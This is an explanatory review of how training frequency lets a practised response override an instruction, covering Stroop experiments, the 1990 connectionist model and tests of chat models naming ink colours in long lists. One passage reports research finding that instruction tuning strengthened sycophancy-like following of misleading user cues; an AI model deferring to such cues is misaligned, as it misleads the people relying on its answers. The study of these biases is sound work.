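# Training-frequency biases in language models: when a practised response overrides an instruction

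## What a practised response is and how its pull is measured

In the Stroop task, a person sees a colour word in ink of a different colour, such as the word RED in green ink, and has to name the ink colour. Most people correctly say "green", but slowly, and occasionally they say "red". Language models, which learn by predicting text, make similar errors. In these errors, the instruction calls for one answer, but the model gives another that training has made far more common for that kind of input. The tests on models borrow the logic and controls of the human task.

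Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, gave 100 students sheets of 100 items in five colours. They took an average of 63.3 seconds a sheet to name the colours of solid squares, and 110.3 seconds, or 74% longer, to name the ink of conflicting colour words. Because they had to correct their mistakes as they went, the interference appears mostly as extra time. When 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the ink, they took only 2.3 seconds longer per 100 words with conflicting colours than with black print, a difference too small to be reliable. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reports rerunning both experiments and getting nearly the same figures. Naming ink took 102.3 seconds with conflicting words and 59.8 without, while reading took 41.6 seconds with conflicting colours and 41.2 without.

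Stroop attributed the fact that words interfere with naming ink colours, and not the other way round, to "the difference in training in the two activities". Educated adults read words all day and seldom name ink colours. To test this explanation, he had 32 students practise naming the ink colours of conflicting words for eight days. Their time for 50 items fell from 49.6 seconds to 32.8. The ink colours also began to interfere with reading, and the time to read words in conflicting inks rose from 19.4 seconds before the practice to 34.8 after it. At a second test, this interference had mostly gone (22.0 seconds).

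A later experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar makes the case for practice better, because it starts from nothing. They taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by colour names, then showed the shapes in conflicting inks. After a little practice the ink disturbed shape naming and the shapes did not disturb ink naming. After moderate practice the disturbance ran equally both ways, and after extensive practice only the shapes disturbed the ink. Shape naming never became faster than ink naming, as MacLeod points out, so a simple race in which the quicker answer gets in first cannot be the explanation. (A small neural network from 1990, trained ten times more on words than on colours, was an attempt to capture these results.)

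Learning to read is a natural version of the same experiment. *I Can Read These Colors* (Arsalidou, Agostino and colleagues, 2013) collects studies in which children under six show no Stroop effect and seven-year-olds do. But interference does not keep growing with practice. In one study in MacLeod's review, it was minimal in first grade, highest in second and third grade, and lower after that. Ménétré and Laganaro (2023), in *The temporal dynamics of the Stroop effect*, cite evidence that this rise and fall becomes a straight line once reading level is taken into account, and they infer that reading and attentional control develop together and interact. So even in people, interference depends on both the strength of the habit and how well the person holds on to the instruction.

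The *practised response* is the answer that training has most often pushed a person or model towards for a given kind of input. The *instructed response* is the answer that the instruction or prompt calls for. An *override* occurs when the practised response replaces the instructed one. *Interference* is broader and covers any measurable delay, increase in errors or loss of probability that the practised response causes, even when the final answer is right. Stroop's extra 47 seconds are interference, although most of the answers were correct in the end.

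### How frequency gets into a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). Jurafsky and Martin set out the training procedure in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model works through an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. At each position it incurs a *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent then shifts the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers the loss. Summed over the training text, the loss is

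$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t).$$

Every occurrence adds one term, so a pattern weighs as much as it is common. Suppose the text holds 100 copies of a passage $c$ followed by the word $a$, and one copy of a passage $d$ followed by the word $b$. Their part of the loss, and the pull it exerts on the weights, are

$$L = -100 \log p(a \mid c) - \log p(b \mid d)$$
$$-\nabla L = 100\, \nabla \log p(a \mid c) + \nabla \log p(b \mid d).$$

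Early in training, when the model gives both words a similarly low probability, the common pattern pulls about 100 times as hard as the rare one. This ratio shrinks as $a$ becomes more probable, because each copy's pull on its word's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. By the time $a$ has a probability of 0.99, its hundred copies together pull about as hard as the one copy of $b$, if $b$'s probability is still near zero.

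How much of the imbalance remains after training depends on whether the model can distinguish the two passages. If $c$ and $d$ are the same passage, the lowest loss comes from matching the counts, which gives $a$ a probability of 100/101. If they differ, for example because one contains an instruction to name the ink, a large enough model can in principle get both right. The loss therefore doesn't require the practised response to override an instruction. An override can still occur because the model learns the rare pattern later and from fewer examples, using weights that the common pattern has already shaped.

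How much later the model learns the rare pattern depends on the training algorithm. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) analyses a toy problem in which each step multiplies the remaining error on a class of words by $1 - \alpha\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of the data in that class and $\alpha$ is the step size. With the 100-to-1 split and a step size of one, the error on the common pattern falls to 1% after a single step, while the rare pattern still has 37% of its error after a hundred steps.

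That calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's update by roughly the size of its recent gradients. This removes much of the rarer pattern's disadvantage. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model both ways, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarer words, while Adam made progress on all of them. The factor of 100 therefore describes the raw pull and is a poor guide to how the finished model will behave. Some of the disadvantage probably remains, because Adam rescales by weight and not by pattern, so when two patterns pull one weight in opposite directions, the more common one still tends to decide which way it moves.

 

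The experiments also count single words, which makes them at best a guide to what happens with whole tasks such as naming ink.

In *instruction tuning*, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, using the same kind of loss, so that it does what users ask. They usually then train it on people's preferences between answers. These stages use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in the main pretraining stage and 45 billion in everything after the base model was finished, a ratio of about 130 to one. For SmolLM3, another open model, the ratio is above 200 to one. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) counts about 2.15 million examples in Olmo 3's instruction-tuning set, and they have to cover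 every sort of request.

Although tuning comes last and visibly changes how a model behaves, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that tuned models tend to keep the distribution they learned from the much larger pretraining set, and to return to it under further training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two stages. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both its own instruction data and the other's, then scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a clustering score where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfect grouping, sorting by pretraining gave 0.104 and sorting by instruction data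 gave 0.028.

Even 0.104 indicates only a loose grouping, and the two base models differ in architecture as well as in training text. The untuned models also showed little bias on the measures that allow a comparison. For example, T5's score for one form of belief bias rose from −0.03 to 0.50 with tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) also reports that base models almost never followed misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, and that tuning strengthened the internal trace of these biases three- to fivefold. Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily remove biases from pretraining, but it can add new ones, so a bias in a chat model is weak evidence about pretraining until someone has checked the base model.

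### Three kinds of item

Suppose a model is asked to name the ink colour of the word RED printed in green, and it answers "red". The practised response of reading the word may have overridden the instruction, or the model may be unable to name ink colours and have read the word instead. One wrong answer cannot distinguish these explanations, so a fair test needs three kinds of item. On a *conflict item* (psychologists say "incongruent"), the practised and instructed responses differ, as with RED in green. On an *agreeing item*, they are the same, as with RED in red. A *neutral control* asks for the same response as the conflict item but has no practised competitor, as with XXXX in green.

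Someone who can name ink colours but is pulled toward reading the word will do well on agreeing items and badly on conflict items. So will someone who cannot name ink colours and reads the word instead. Only the neutral items tell the two apart, because the first person does well on them and the second does not. The agreeing items show how much the habit helps when it gives the right answer, and they also reveal whether a subject is distracted by any word at all.

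Arsalidou and colleagues used all three with children and adults, who pressed a coloured key to give the ink colour. Average response times and error rates for three of their groups were:

| Group | Neutral (row of x's) | Agreeing | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 (ages 7–8) | 905 ms, 16% | 901 ms, 23% | 962 ms, 33% |
| Grade 6 (ages 11–12) | 804 ms, 6% | 764 ms, 6% | 886 ms, 12% |
| Adults | 692 ms, 2% | 649 ms, 2% | 736 ms, 2% |

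The adults were 44 milliseconds slower on conflict items than on rows of x's but no less accurate, so they showed interference without extra errors. The second-graders got a third of the conflict items wrong, but they also got 16% of the rows of x's wrong, where there was no word to read. That leaves 17 percentage points of errors that could be due to the conflicting word. Some of those may not be overrides, because the researchers counted a failure to respond in time as an error, and an error is an override only if the wrong answer is the practised one.

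Choosing a neutral control is difficult because the choice changes the measured interference. MacLeod describes a 1969 experiment in which people took 777 milliseconds on conflicting words, 645 on agreeing words and 541 on rows of X's, so even agreeing words slowed them relative to the X's. An unrelated word such as TABLE would have given a different baseline, because almost any string of letters slows ink naming a little. In *The Stroop Effect*, an encyclopedia entry from 2015, MacLeod notes a small but reliable slowing even for unpronounceable nonsense. The share of agreeing items, which Stroop himself never used, also affects the result. In another experiment from the 1991 review, interference rose from 35 to 66 milliseconds as that share went from none to three quarters, presumably because the word had become worth attending to.

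With language models, researchers can often read the probabilities directly. A convenient measure is the *log-probability margin*, the log-probability of the instructed answer minus that of the practised one, which is positive when the instructed answer is more likely. In an invented example, a model is told to name the ink colour. For XXXX in green ink, it gives "green" a probability of 0.90 and "red" 0.02, a margin of 3.8. For RED in green ink, it gives "green" 0.60 and "red" 0.30, a margin of 0.7. If the model always outputs its most likely answer, it is right both times, so its accuracy is unchanged even though the word "RED" has greatly reduced the margin.

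Even a clean measurement of the pull leaves its cause open, and there are several possible explanations. The simplest is unequal training frequency, which predicts that changing how often each response appears in training, with everything else fixed, will change the pull. Another is sensible use of a *prior*, the probability a model gives an answer before it takes the particular instruction or evidence into account. In the same way, someone who half-hears a familiar phrase is reasonable to assume that they heard it correctly. If this is the cause, the pull should fade as the input gets clearer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found some support for this in six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models weighted conflicting cues in the order of their reliability, though at only 11 to 82% of the ideal strength. The model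 may instead lack a control mechanism that keeps the task in force against a strong competing response, as attention does for an adult in the Stroop task. One place to look for this is in chat models naming ink colours in long lists. With images, the cause could also be weak perception. Xie and Alanwar cite studies in which vision-language models often answered without using the image, and a model that barely registers the ink should fail on neutral controls as well. Finally, the model may treat an odd request as a mistake and answer the question it infers the user meant. If so, a sentence confirming that the request is deliberate should bring back the instructed response.

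## A small network trained ten times more on words than on colours

Unequal training frequency is the easiest of these explanations to test on its own, because researchers can set the frequencies in an artificial network and hold everything else fixed. In *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) trained a twelve-unit network to read words and name colours, training it about ten times as often on words. The network reproduced most of the human Stroop pattern.

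The usual explanation at the time divided mental processes into automatic and controlled ones. Reading was automatic, meaning fast and hard to switch off, and naming a colour was controlled, meaning slow and dependent on attention. MacLeod traces the idea to James McKeen Cattell, who wrote in 1886, before the Stroop task existed, that the link between a word and its name had "taken place so often that the process has become automatic". Cohen and colleagues kept Cattell's explanation that practice matters but dropped the division into two kinds of process. In their network, both tasks use the same machinery and differ only in *pathway strength*, the size of the connection weights on the route from stimulus to response.

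### Twelve units and four training patterns

The colour pathway has two input units, for red and green ink, and both connect to a pair of intermediate units. The word pathway has the same arrangement for the words RED and GREEN. All four intermediate units feed the same two output units, for the responses "red" and "green", where the pathways can conflict. The remaining two units are *task units*, one for the instruction "name the ink" and the other for "read the word".

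Each unit adds up the activations $a_i$ that reach it, weighted by its connections $w_{ij}$, and adds a constant bias $b_j$. The logistic function turns this net input into an activation between 0 and 1:

$$\text{net}_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(\text{net}_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{net}_j}}.$$

This curve is steepest at a net input of 0 and almost flat far below it, so an input that strongly affects a unit resting at 0 has much less effect on one resting at −4. Every intermediate unit has a bias of about −4, which keeps it on the flat part of the curve. Switching on the ink-naming task unit adds 4 to both colour units, making them more responsive to input, while the word units stay at −4. Both colour units get the same boost, so the instruction doesn't indicate which colour is correct.

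Cohen and colleagues simulated response times by making each unit respond to a running average of its net input, so that activation builds up over many cycles. On every cycle, each response gains evidence in proportion to its output unit's lead over the other, plus random noise. The first response to reach a fixed threshold is the network's answer, and the number of cycles represents the response time.

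Cohen and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer and works backwards through the network, adjusting weights to reduce the error. The four training patterns were the words RED and GREEN with the reading task, and red and green ink with the naming task. The word patterns appeared in every pass through the training set, and each colour pattern appeared with a probability of 0.1. They left out all conflict and agreeing items because they assumed people rarely meet them in ordinary life. They also fixed the biases and the task units' weights by hand, so training changed only the two pathways.

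The evidence for the theory is the network's relative speeds, not its accuracy on conflict items. Cohen and colleagues continued training until the network got all twelve test items right within 50 cycles. Those items included conflict items, so the network was certain to name the ink correctly by the end of training, but the stopping rule did not determine the relative speeds.

### A conflict item in numbers

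*Effects of Damage to the CDM Stroop Model*, by Wiles, Chenery and colleagues, lists the trained weights in rounded form. The weights from input to intermediate units are 2.2 for colours and 2.6 for words, and those from intermediate to output units are 1.3 for colours and 2.5 for words. Each weight is positive towards the matching unit and negative towards the other. After ten times as much practice, the word pathway's output weights are only about twice as large as the colour pathway's, because here too the corrections shrink as the error shrinks.

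Suppose the task is to name the ink, and the item is the word GREEN in red ink. The colour units start at a net input of 0, an activation of 0.50. The red ink raises one of them to 0.90 and lowers the other to 0.10. The word units start at −4, an activation of 0.018. The word GREEN raises one of them by 2.6, to a net input of −1.4 and an activation of 0.198, and the other falls to about 0.001. The gap between the two units is thus 0.80 in the colour pathway and 0.197 in the word pathway. Multiplying each gap by its output weight gives the support for each response:

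$$\text{ink, for "red"}: \quad 1.3 \times (0.90 - 0.10) = 1.04$$
$$\text{word, for "green"}: \quad 2.5 \times (0.198 - 0.001) = 0.49$$

The net input is 1.04 − 0.49 = 0.55 for the "red" unit and −0.55 for the "green" unit. The unit for the ink colour, "red", therefore leads, but by only about half as much as it would with no word present. The same calculation for the other two kinds of item gives the table below. The last column shows the number of cycles needed to reach the threshold at a steady lead, ignoring noise and the time that activation takes to build up.

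| Red ink with | Net input to "red" | Lead in activation | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 1.04 | 0.48 | 21 |
| GREEN | 0.55 | 0.27 | 37 |
| RED | 1.53 | 0.64 | 16 |

A conflicting word slows the network's response by 16 cycles, while an agreeing word speeds it up by only 5, although both shift the net input by 0.49. People show the same imbalance. It arises in the network partly because the logistic curve flattens as the correct response nears its maximum activation, so extra support changes the activation less than an equal amount of opposition does.

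When the task is to read the word RED in green ink, the attended word contributes 2.15 to "red" and the unattended ink contributes only 0.18 to "green". The ink slows the response by less than one cycle.

If the instruction suppresses the word less well, so that the word units rest at −2 instead of −4, GREEN brings its unit to a net input of 0.6 and an activation of 0.65. The word's support then rises to 2.5 × (0.65 − 0.01) = 1.59, which exceeds the ink's 1.04, so the network answers "green". The value of −2 is illustrative, since the unattended units in the published simulations rested between −4.0 and −4.9. The instruction can also fail by boosting the colour pathway too little. With the word units back at −4, "red" keeps its lead until the ink-naming unit falls to about a third of its full strength. In both cases the word overrides the instruction without any change in the trained weights.

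### What the simulations reproduced

The first simulation covered the basic effect. In *Learning and Automaticity*, a university tutorial on the network, McAuley and Wiles (1998) report that people took 650 milliseconds to name a plain colour, 860 with a conflicting word and 570 with an agreeing one. Reading took 450 milliseconds for a plain word, 460 with conflicting ink and 445 with agreeing ink. The network matched this pattern, including how little the ink affected reading. The close match in milliseconds is less impressive than the match in pattern, because Cohen and colleagues converted the network's cycles to milliseconds with a line fitted to the human data. Between experiments, they also adjusted how strongly the task units suppressed the ignored pathway.

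A second simulation tested whether words interfere with colour naming simply because people read words faster than they name colours. If so, a colour shown early enough should interfere with reading. Glaser and Glaser tested this in 1982 and found no interference even when the colour appeared 400 milliseconds before the word. The network showed slight interference, much less than words cause in colour naming, because a weak pathway sends little to the output however early it starts. The network matched people's results less closely when the word came first. People largely escaped interference if the word appeared more than 200 milliseconds before the colour, but the network's interference grew. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people become used to the word, a process the network lacks.

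Two other simulations varied attention. In the first, lowering the activity of a task unit slowed both tasks, so even the stronger pathway depended on attention to some extent. Colour naming needed a stronger task signal than reading to reach the same speed, and a still stronger one when a conflicting word was present. The second simulation used pictures of animals with words printed on them. People took 781 milliseconds to name a picture when the word was another possible answer, and 748 when it named an animal that was never an answer. The network gave 777 and 750, although Cohen and colleagues had chosen one of its biases to fit these data.

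The network also improved with practice as people do. Over 100,000 passes of training on colour naming, its response time followed a power law, in which each further reduction takes more repetitions than the last. But it followed this curve only because the researchers had given it useful input weights at the start. When it had to learn those too, progress was slow for a long time at first. Language models learn their internal representations from scratch, so the power law may be a poor guide to how a practised response develops in them.

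### Twenty days of naming shapes

Psychologists had disputed the role of practice since at least 1915, when Warner Brown found that practice left the ratio of colour-naming time to reading time roughly constant. According to MacLeod, Brown concluded that unequal practice could not explain the difference between the two times, and others disagreed.

The best human evidence that practice causes the effect is still MacLeod and Dunbar's 1988 experiment with unfamiliar shapes. Cohen and colleagues report the amount of practice at each test:

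| Practice per shape | Effect of ink colour on naming shapes | Effect of shapes on naming ink |
|---|---|---|
| 72 trials (day 1) | Large interference | None |
| 504 trials (day 5) | Interference | Some interference |
| 2,520 trials (day 20) | Much smaller interference | Large interference |

The reversal undermines the division of processes into automatic and controlled, because naming an ink colour looks controlled when it competes with a word and automatic when it competes with a newly named shape.

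Grégoire and Poulin-Charronnat (2019) found in *Does a non-practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* that shapes still interfered with colour naming three months after the training. When Stroop had people practise naming ink colours, the resulting interference faded much sooner, possibly because everyday reading undid it.

To simulate the shape experiment, Cohen and colleagues added an untrained third pathway to the network and gave it the same number of repetitions per shape as people had received. As in the experiment, colour naming interfered with shape naming at first, and the direction reversed with training. The amount of practice at colour naming had hardly changed, so interference depends on a pathway's strength relative to its competitor's.

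The network did not match people perfectly. It was far too slow at first, and Cohen and colleagues had to add a slower, ready-made route to represent the deliberate strategies that people use on a new task. At the midpoint of training, people showed strong interference in both directions, while the network showed only a little. The human interference was about as large then as at the start and end of training. This counts against an explanation that Cohen and colleagues considered, that the midpoint figure averaged some people disturbed by shapes and others by ink, because such an average should be smaller.

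Cohen and colleagues also describe shape naming as slightly faster than ink naming by day 20, which contradicts the basis of MacLeod's argument against a simple race. If they are right, a race could explain the final reversal, and the case against that explanation depends more on the experiments that showed the colour early.

In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Cohen and colleagues also accept that the *consistency* of practice may be as important as its amount. A printed word almost always calls for the same spoken response, but the colour red is also associated with heat, embarrassment and stopping. Stroop himself had favoured a similar explanation, in which a word evokes one response and a colour evokes several.

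The shape experiment partly separates consistency from repetition. Each shape had a single name from the first day, yet the shapes did not disturb ink naming until people had practised for longer, so consistency without repetition was not enough. But most adults have probably named colours far more than 2,520 times, and shape naming still overtook colour naming. The total number of repetitions over a lifetime is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and recent or consistent practice may matter more.

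How well words predict colours within an experiment also matters. Blais and Besner found that a word's visual familiarity altered the Stroop effect only when words and colours were correlated. They concluded that none of four leading theories, including pathway strength, could explain all their results.

### More than two colours

The original network had only two possible colours. When Kanne et al. (1998) enlarged it in *Explorations of Cohen, Dunbar, and McClelland (1990) Connectionist Model of Stroop-Performance*, they found that it failed to reproduce the overall difference in speed between reading and colour naming. In their human data, adding colours to the task slowed colour naming more than reading, but in the enlarged networks it slowed reading more.

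Cohen, Usher and McClelland (1998), in *A PDP Approach to Set Size Effects Within the Stroop Task*, replied that the enlarged networks had left out part of the theory (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a style of neural network). Attention is supposed to put every relevant unit, including the output units, on the steep part of the logistic curve. This happens automatically with two responses because the excitation and inhibition reaching each output unit cancel out at rest, but with four they don't, and the output units rest too low. Cohen and colleagues took the weights of a four-colour network that Kanne et al. had trained, corrected the resting levels and increased the attentional effect. As the number of colours rose from two to four, colour naming on neutral items slowed from 32.5 to 37.4 cycles, and reading from 24.2 to 27.2.

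That gets the direction right, but it required a different output bias for each combination of task and number of colours. Colour naming still slowed less than it does in people, and reading probably slowed too much. Cohen and colleagues also conceded a basic limitation in how the network handles competition. Each unit excites the responses it supports and inhibits the others, so when several alternatives are partly active, their effects can cancel out. In later versions, the units within a layer inhibited one another instead. These versions fitted more of the data but did not yet have a learning mechanism, so they could not show how practice produces interference.

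The network also makes too few errors. Wiles and colleagues adapted it to data from people with very mild Alzheimer's disease, who often read the word aloud when asked for its colour. They matched most of the response times, but not these errors. Evidence for a response builds up in proportion to its lead over the other, so the trailing response falls further behind on average and almost never reaches the threshold first. The network therefore models interference better than it models the occasional override in someone who usually follows the instruction.

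### Interference without unequal practice

A more recent model produces interference without being trained more on words than on colours. Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, object that earlier models adjust pathway strengths without explaining why interference should exist. Their model uses two self-organising maps, which are grids of units where training places similar items close together. One map holds 16 colours, arranged by their red, green and blue values, and the other holds the colours' Spanish names, arranged by sound. Both maps were trained on the same 16 items for the same number of passes.

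To name a colour, the model activates the colour map, which gradually passes activity to the word map. A competing word activates the word map directly. Within each map, units excite their near neighbours and inhibit the rest, so a broad patch of activity shrinks towards one spot. The model answers once its uncertainty about the name falls below one bit, which is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

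The strength of the competing word is an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Prabhakaran and colleagues tried 21 values and selected 0.45 as the best balance between errors on conflict items and speed on conflict and agreeing items. At that setting the model was right on all agreeing items, 87.5% of items with no word and 83.0% of conflict items. Its correct answers took about 36 steps longer with no word than with an agreeing word, and 55 steps longer with a conflicting one. They interpret interference as a side effect of a useful habit. In daily life the words around us may agree with what we see more often than not, so letting them influence our responses, which is close to using a sensible prior, saves time on average but hurts performance on the rare conflict.

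The result is weak because there were only 16 neutral items. Their 87.5% accuracy means 14 correct answers, and one more mistake would have put it below the accuracy for conflict items. The response times also differ from the human pattern. Compared with no word, an agreeing word shortened responses by 36 steps and a conflicting word lengthened them by only 19, whereas conflicting words usually slow people more than agreeing words speed them up. Prabhakaran and colleagues also didn't simulate word reading, so their model leaves unexplained why ink colour doesn't interfere with it, or why 20 days of practice should reverse the direction of interference for shapes. The model does show that interference alone doesn't prove unequal training.

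### An instruction that is built in

LibreTexts' *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing* reports that the 1990 network, with its labels changed, has served as a model for a wide range of other phenomena. Relabelling it again as a small language model is partly justified, because the network shows that unequal practice is enough to produce one-sided interference between two tasks that use the same mechanism, even if training contains no conflict items. This result does not depend on the network being small.

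The comparison fails for the instruction, because the network's designers chose the task units' weights by hand. The ink-naming unit works at full strength even though the network has practised naming inks a tenth as often as reading. Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote that other simulations had learned these weights, but they do not explore the consequences. In their 1998 reply, they still listed how task units develop as an open question outside the scope of their model.

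A language model has no ready-made task unit. Its instruction is text that passes through the same trained weights as the rest of the input, and the model has to learn from examples how that text should change its response. Some researchers doubt that transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a comparable form of control. If they do, low training frequency could leave both the route to a rare task's answer and the instruction itself weak. In the 1990 network, it could affect only the route, because the designers set the strength of the instruction themselves. When a language model wrongly gives the practised response, either weakness could be responsible, and researchers can't tell which from the answer alone.

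## Chat models naming ink colours in long lists

A chat model receives its instruction as a sentence in the prompt, with no hand-set task unit to enforce it. In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (PNAS Nexus, June 2026), Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan tested how well such an instruction holds in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time. When colour words appeared in conflicting ink colours, both models usually named the ink correctly in short lists but mostly failed in long ones.

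On each trial, the model was given an image of one to 40 words and told either to read the words or to name their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) lists five conditions: colour words in matching ink, colour words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and rows of X. The last two were neutral controls. Each row of X had as many letters as a colour word, according to heise's *Stroop effect*.

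### Accuracy by list length

When every word conflicted with its ink colour, GPT-4o's accuracy fell steeply as the list grew. The percentages below come from PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, and, for 20 words, from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. The last column is each percentage multiplied by the length of the list.

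| Conflicting words in the image | GPT-4o's accuracy | Inks named correctly per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

GPT-4o got about five inks right however long the list was, as would happen if it began by naming the inks correctly and then switched to reading the words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern, because it got about 15 right in a list of 20 words (76%) but only about 10 in a list of 40 (24%). The longer list must have made it miss some items it would have got right in a shorter one, so its accuracy depends on the length of the whole list as well as how far through the list it is.

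Both models read the words almost perfectly at every list length. They also did very well on lists where each word matched its ink colour, although a model can get those right by reading the words.

In September 2025 the team ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that these newer models showed only "slight" improvements. The detailed results by list length come from two 2024 models, so the most capable models of late 2026 may behave differently.

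Press accounts disagree about how far accuracy fell. Dolan reports that GPT-4o scored 1% at both 20 and 40 words, and that Claude scored 10% at 40. The journal's press release gives 15% for GPT-4o and 24% for Claude at 40 words. Patel gave the same figures when he summarised the first version of the study on Bluesky (suketupatel.bsky.social, 2025). Dolan's lower figures are probably for the conflict items in mixed lists. PNAS Nexus reports accuracy near 0% on those items, and Skeptical Science's *Why AI Forgets What You Asked It To Do* reports that GPT-4o got almost none of them right in the longer mixed lists.

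The two sets of figures point to different kinds of failure. A model that always reads the word instead of naming its ink colour scores 0% on conflict items, while one that guesses among four colours, for example, scores about 25%. Claude's 24% on the longest conflicting lists could therefore come from guessing. In the abstract of the first version, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025, *Supplementary Materials*) wrote that accuracy fell "toward chance levels", but the published abstract describes a near-total collapse. The mixed lists give clearer evidence of override, because guessing would not bring accuracy down to nearly zero.

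The reason models do worse on mixed lists is less clear. People also show more interference when more of the words match their ink colours, but a chat model has a further reason to make mistakes. It writes its answers in sequence, and each one depends partly on those before it. In a mixed list, the correct answers to the matching items are the same as the printed words, so the answers begin to look like those of a reading exercise. Scoring the answers by position, or asking about one word at a time, would test this explanation.

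Human and model accuracy can be compared only loosely. TechRadar gives a human accuracy of about 95% in tests lasting up to an hour, and suketupatel.bsky.social gives 97% over 1,500 words. Both figures seem to come from other experiments, not from people looking at the same images. Stroop's students got through sheets of 100 conflicting words, so 40 is well within human ability. But they could look at one word at a time and correct themselves, while the model processes the whole image before it answers.

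### What the rows of X rule out

Both models named the colours of rows of X almost perfectly, so they could distinguish the colours and name them. This is also evidence against two other explanations, that the model loses its place in a long list and that it has weak *binding*. A model with weak binding detects which colours are in the image but not which item each belongs to. To name the rows' colours in order, a model has to keep its place and match each colour to the right row, with no words to help it.

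Still, the X condition rules these problems out only for images without words. A real word may take up so much of the model's internal description of an item that less information about its colour survives. The binding would then fail for words even though it worked for X's, and the model might answer with the word because it had little other information to use.

The results for neutral office words make this a serious possibility. A word such as DESK suggests no rival colour, yet suketupatel.bsky.social reports 75% accuracy on office words, compared with 100% on rows of X and 57 to 75% on conflicting words. The range for conflicting words matches the results for ten-word lists. If the 75% for office words also comes from ten-word lists, accuracy fell by 25 points without any conflicting colour name, which is more than half of GPT-4o's 43-point loss on conflicting words. In people, an unrelated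 word usually slows ink naming only a little.

The published summaries give only the models' accuracy on these items, not their answers, which would help to explain the errors. An answer of "desk" would mean that reading had overridden the instruction even though the word didn't name a competing colour, while a wrong colour would mean that the model's perception of colour had worsened.

### The argument that transformers lack control

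Patel and his colleagues attribute the collapse to the design of the transformer. They divide human attention into alerting, orienting and executive control. Executive control maintains a goal and suppresses responses that conflict with it. Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, but it only sets how much each part of the input affects the processing of another. Patel told Dolan that this places a "soft constraint" on reading, whereas executive control would place a hard one. According to the published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, transformers also fail to increase control as interference rises.

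A transformer's attention gives each piece of input $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights are all above zero and sum to one, so the mechanism can reduce an irrelevant word's weight but never remove it entirely. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant piece of input has a score of 3 and each of $n$ irrelevant pieces has a score of 0. The relevant piece then gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+n)$, which falls from 0.80 with five irrelevant pieces to 0.33 with 40, even though the scores are unchanged.

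This dilution would explain an effect of length without assuming that the models lack a control system. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, found a similar effect in the n-back task, which requires comparing each item with the one N places earlier. As N grew, the models' attention became more spread out, and they suggest that this spread may limit performance. Dilution alone can't explain the Stroop results, though, because it should also affect long rows of X, so the error must also depend on a competing response.

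The formula is also compatible with a transformer holding on to an instruction. If training raised the relevant score from 3 to 8, its weight among 40 competitors would be 0.99. Later layers can also suppress what earlier layers have added by subtracting it. A presentation published by the National Academies cites work by Traylor and others (2024) in which transformers trained on human working-memory tasks developed mechanisms resembling the brain's gating, which controls what enters memory. So the architecture can support at least some kinds of control, but whether a particular model has them depends on its training.

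Patel's results also show that the instruction has a strong effect. Given the same five conflicting words, GPT-4o read them when asked to read and usually named the inks when asked for colours. It followed the colour instruction less reliably as the list grew.

### Other tests of suppression

If transformers had no general way of suppressing a practised response, they should also do badly on other tasks that require such suppression. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CogBattery* by giving text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight (downloadable) models and comparing the results with published human data. Their Stroop task replaced the ink with a written colour label, which the model had to give while ignoring the accompanying word.

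The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6% on agreeing items to 55.5% on conflict items, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of conflict items, which accounts for more than four fifths of their errors on those items. People did so on 4.2%. This version has no image, so poor colour vision can't be the cause. It also has no neutral items, so a model that misunderstood the label and read the word would give the same pattern. Hou and colleagues note that they did not test people on the text versions, and that the people in the original experiments worked under time pressure.

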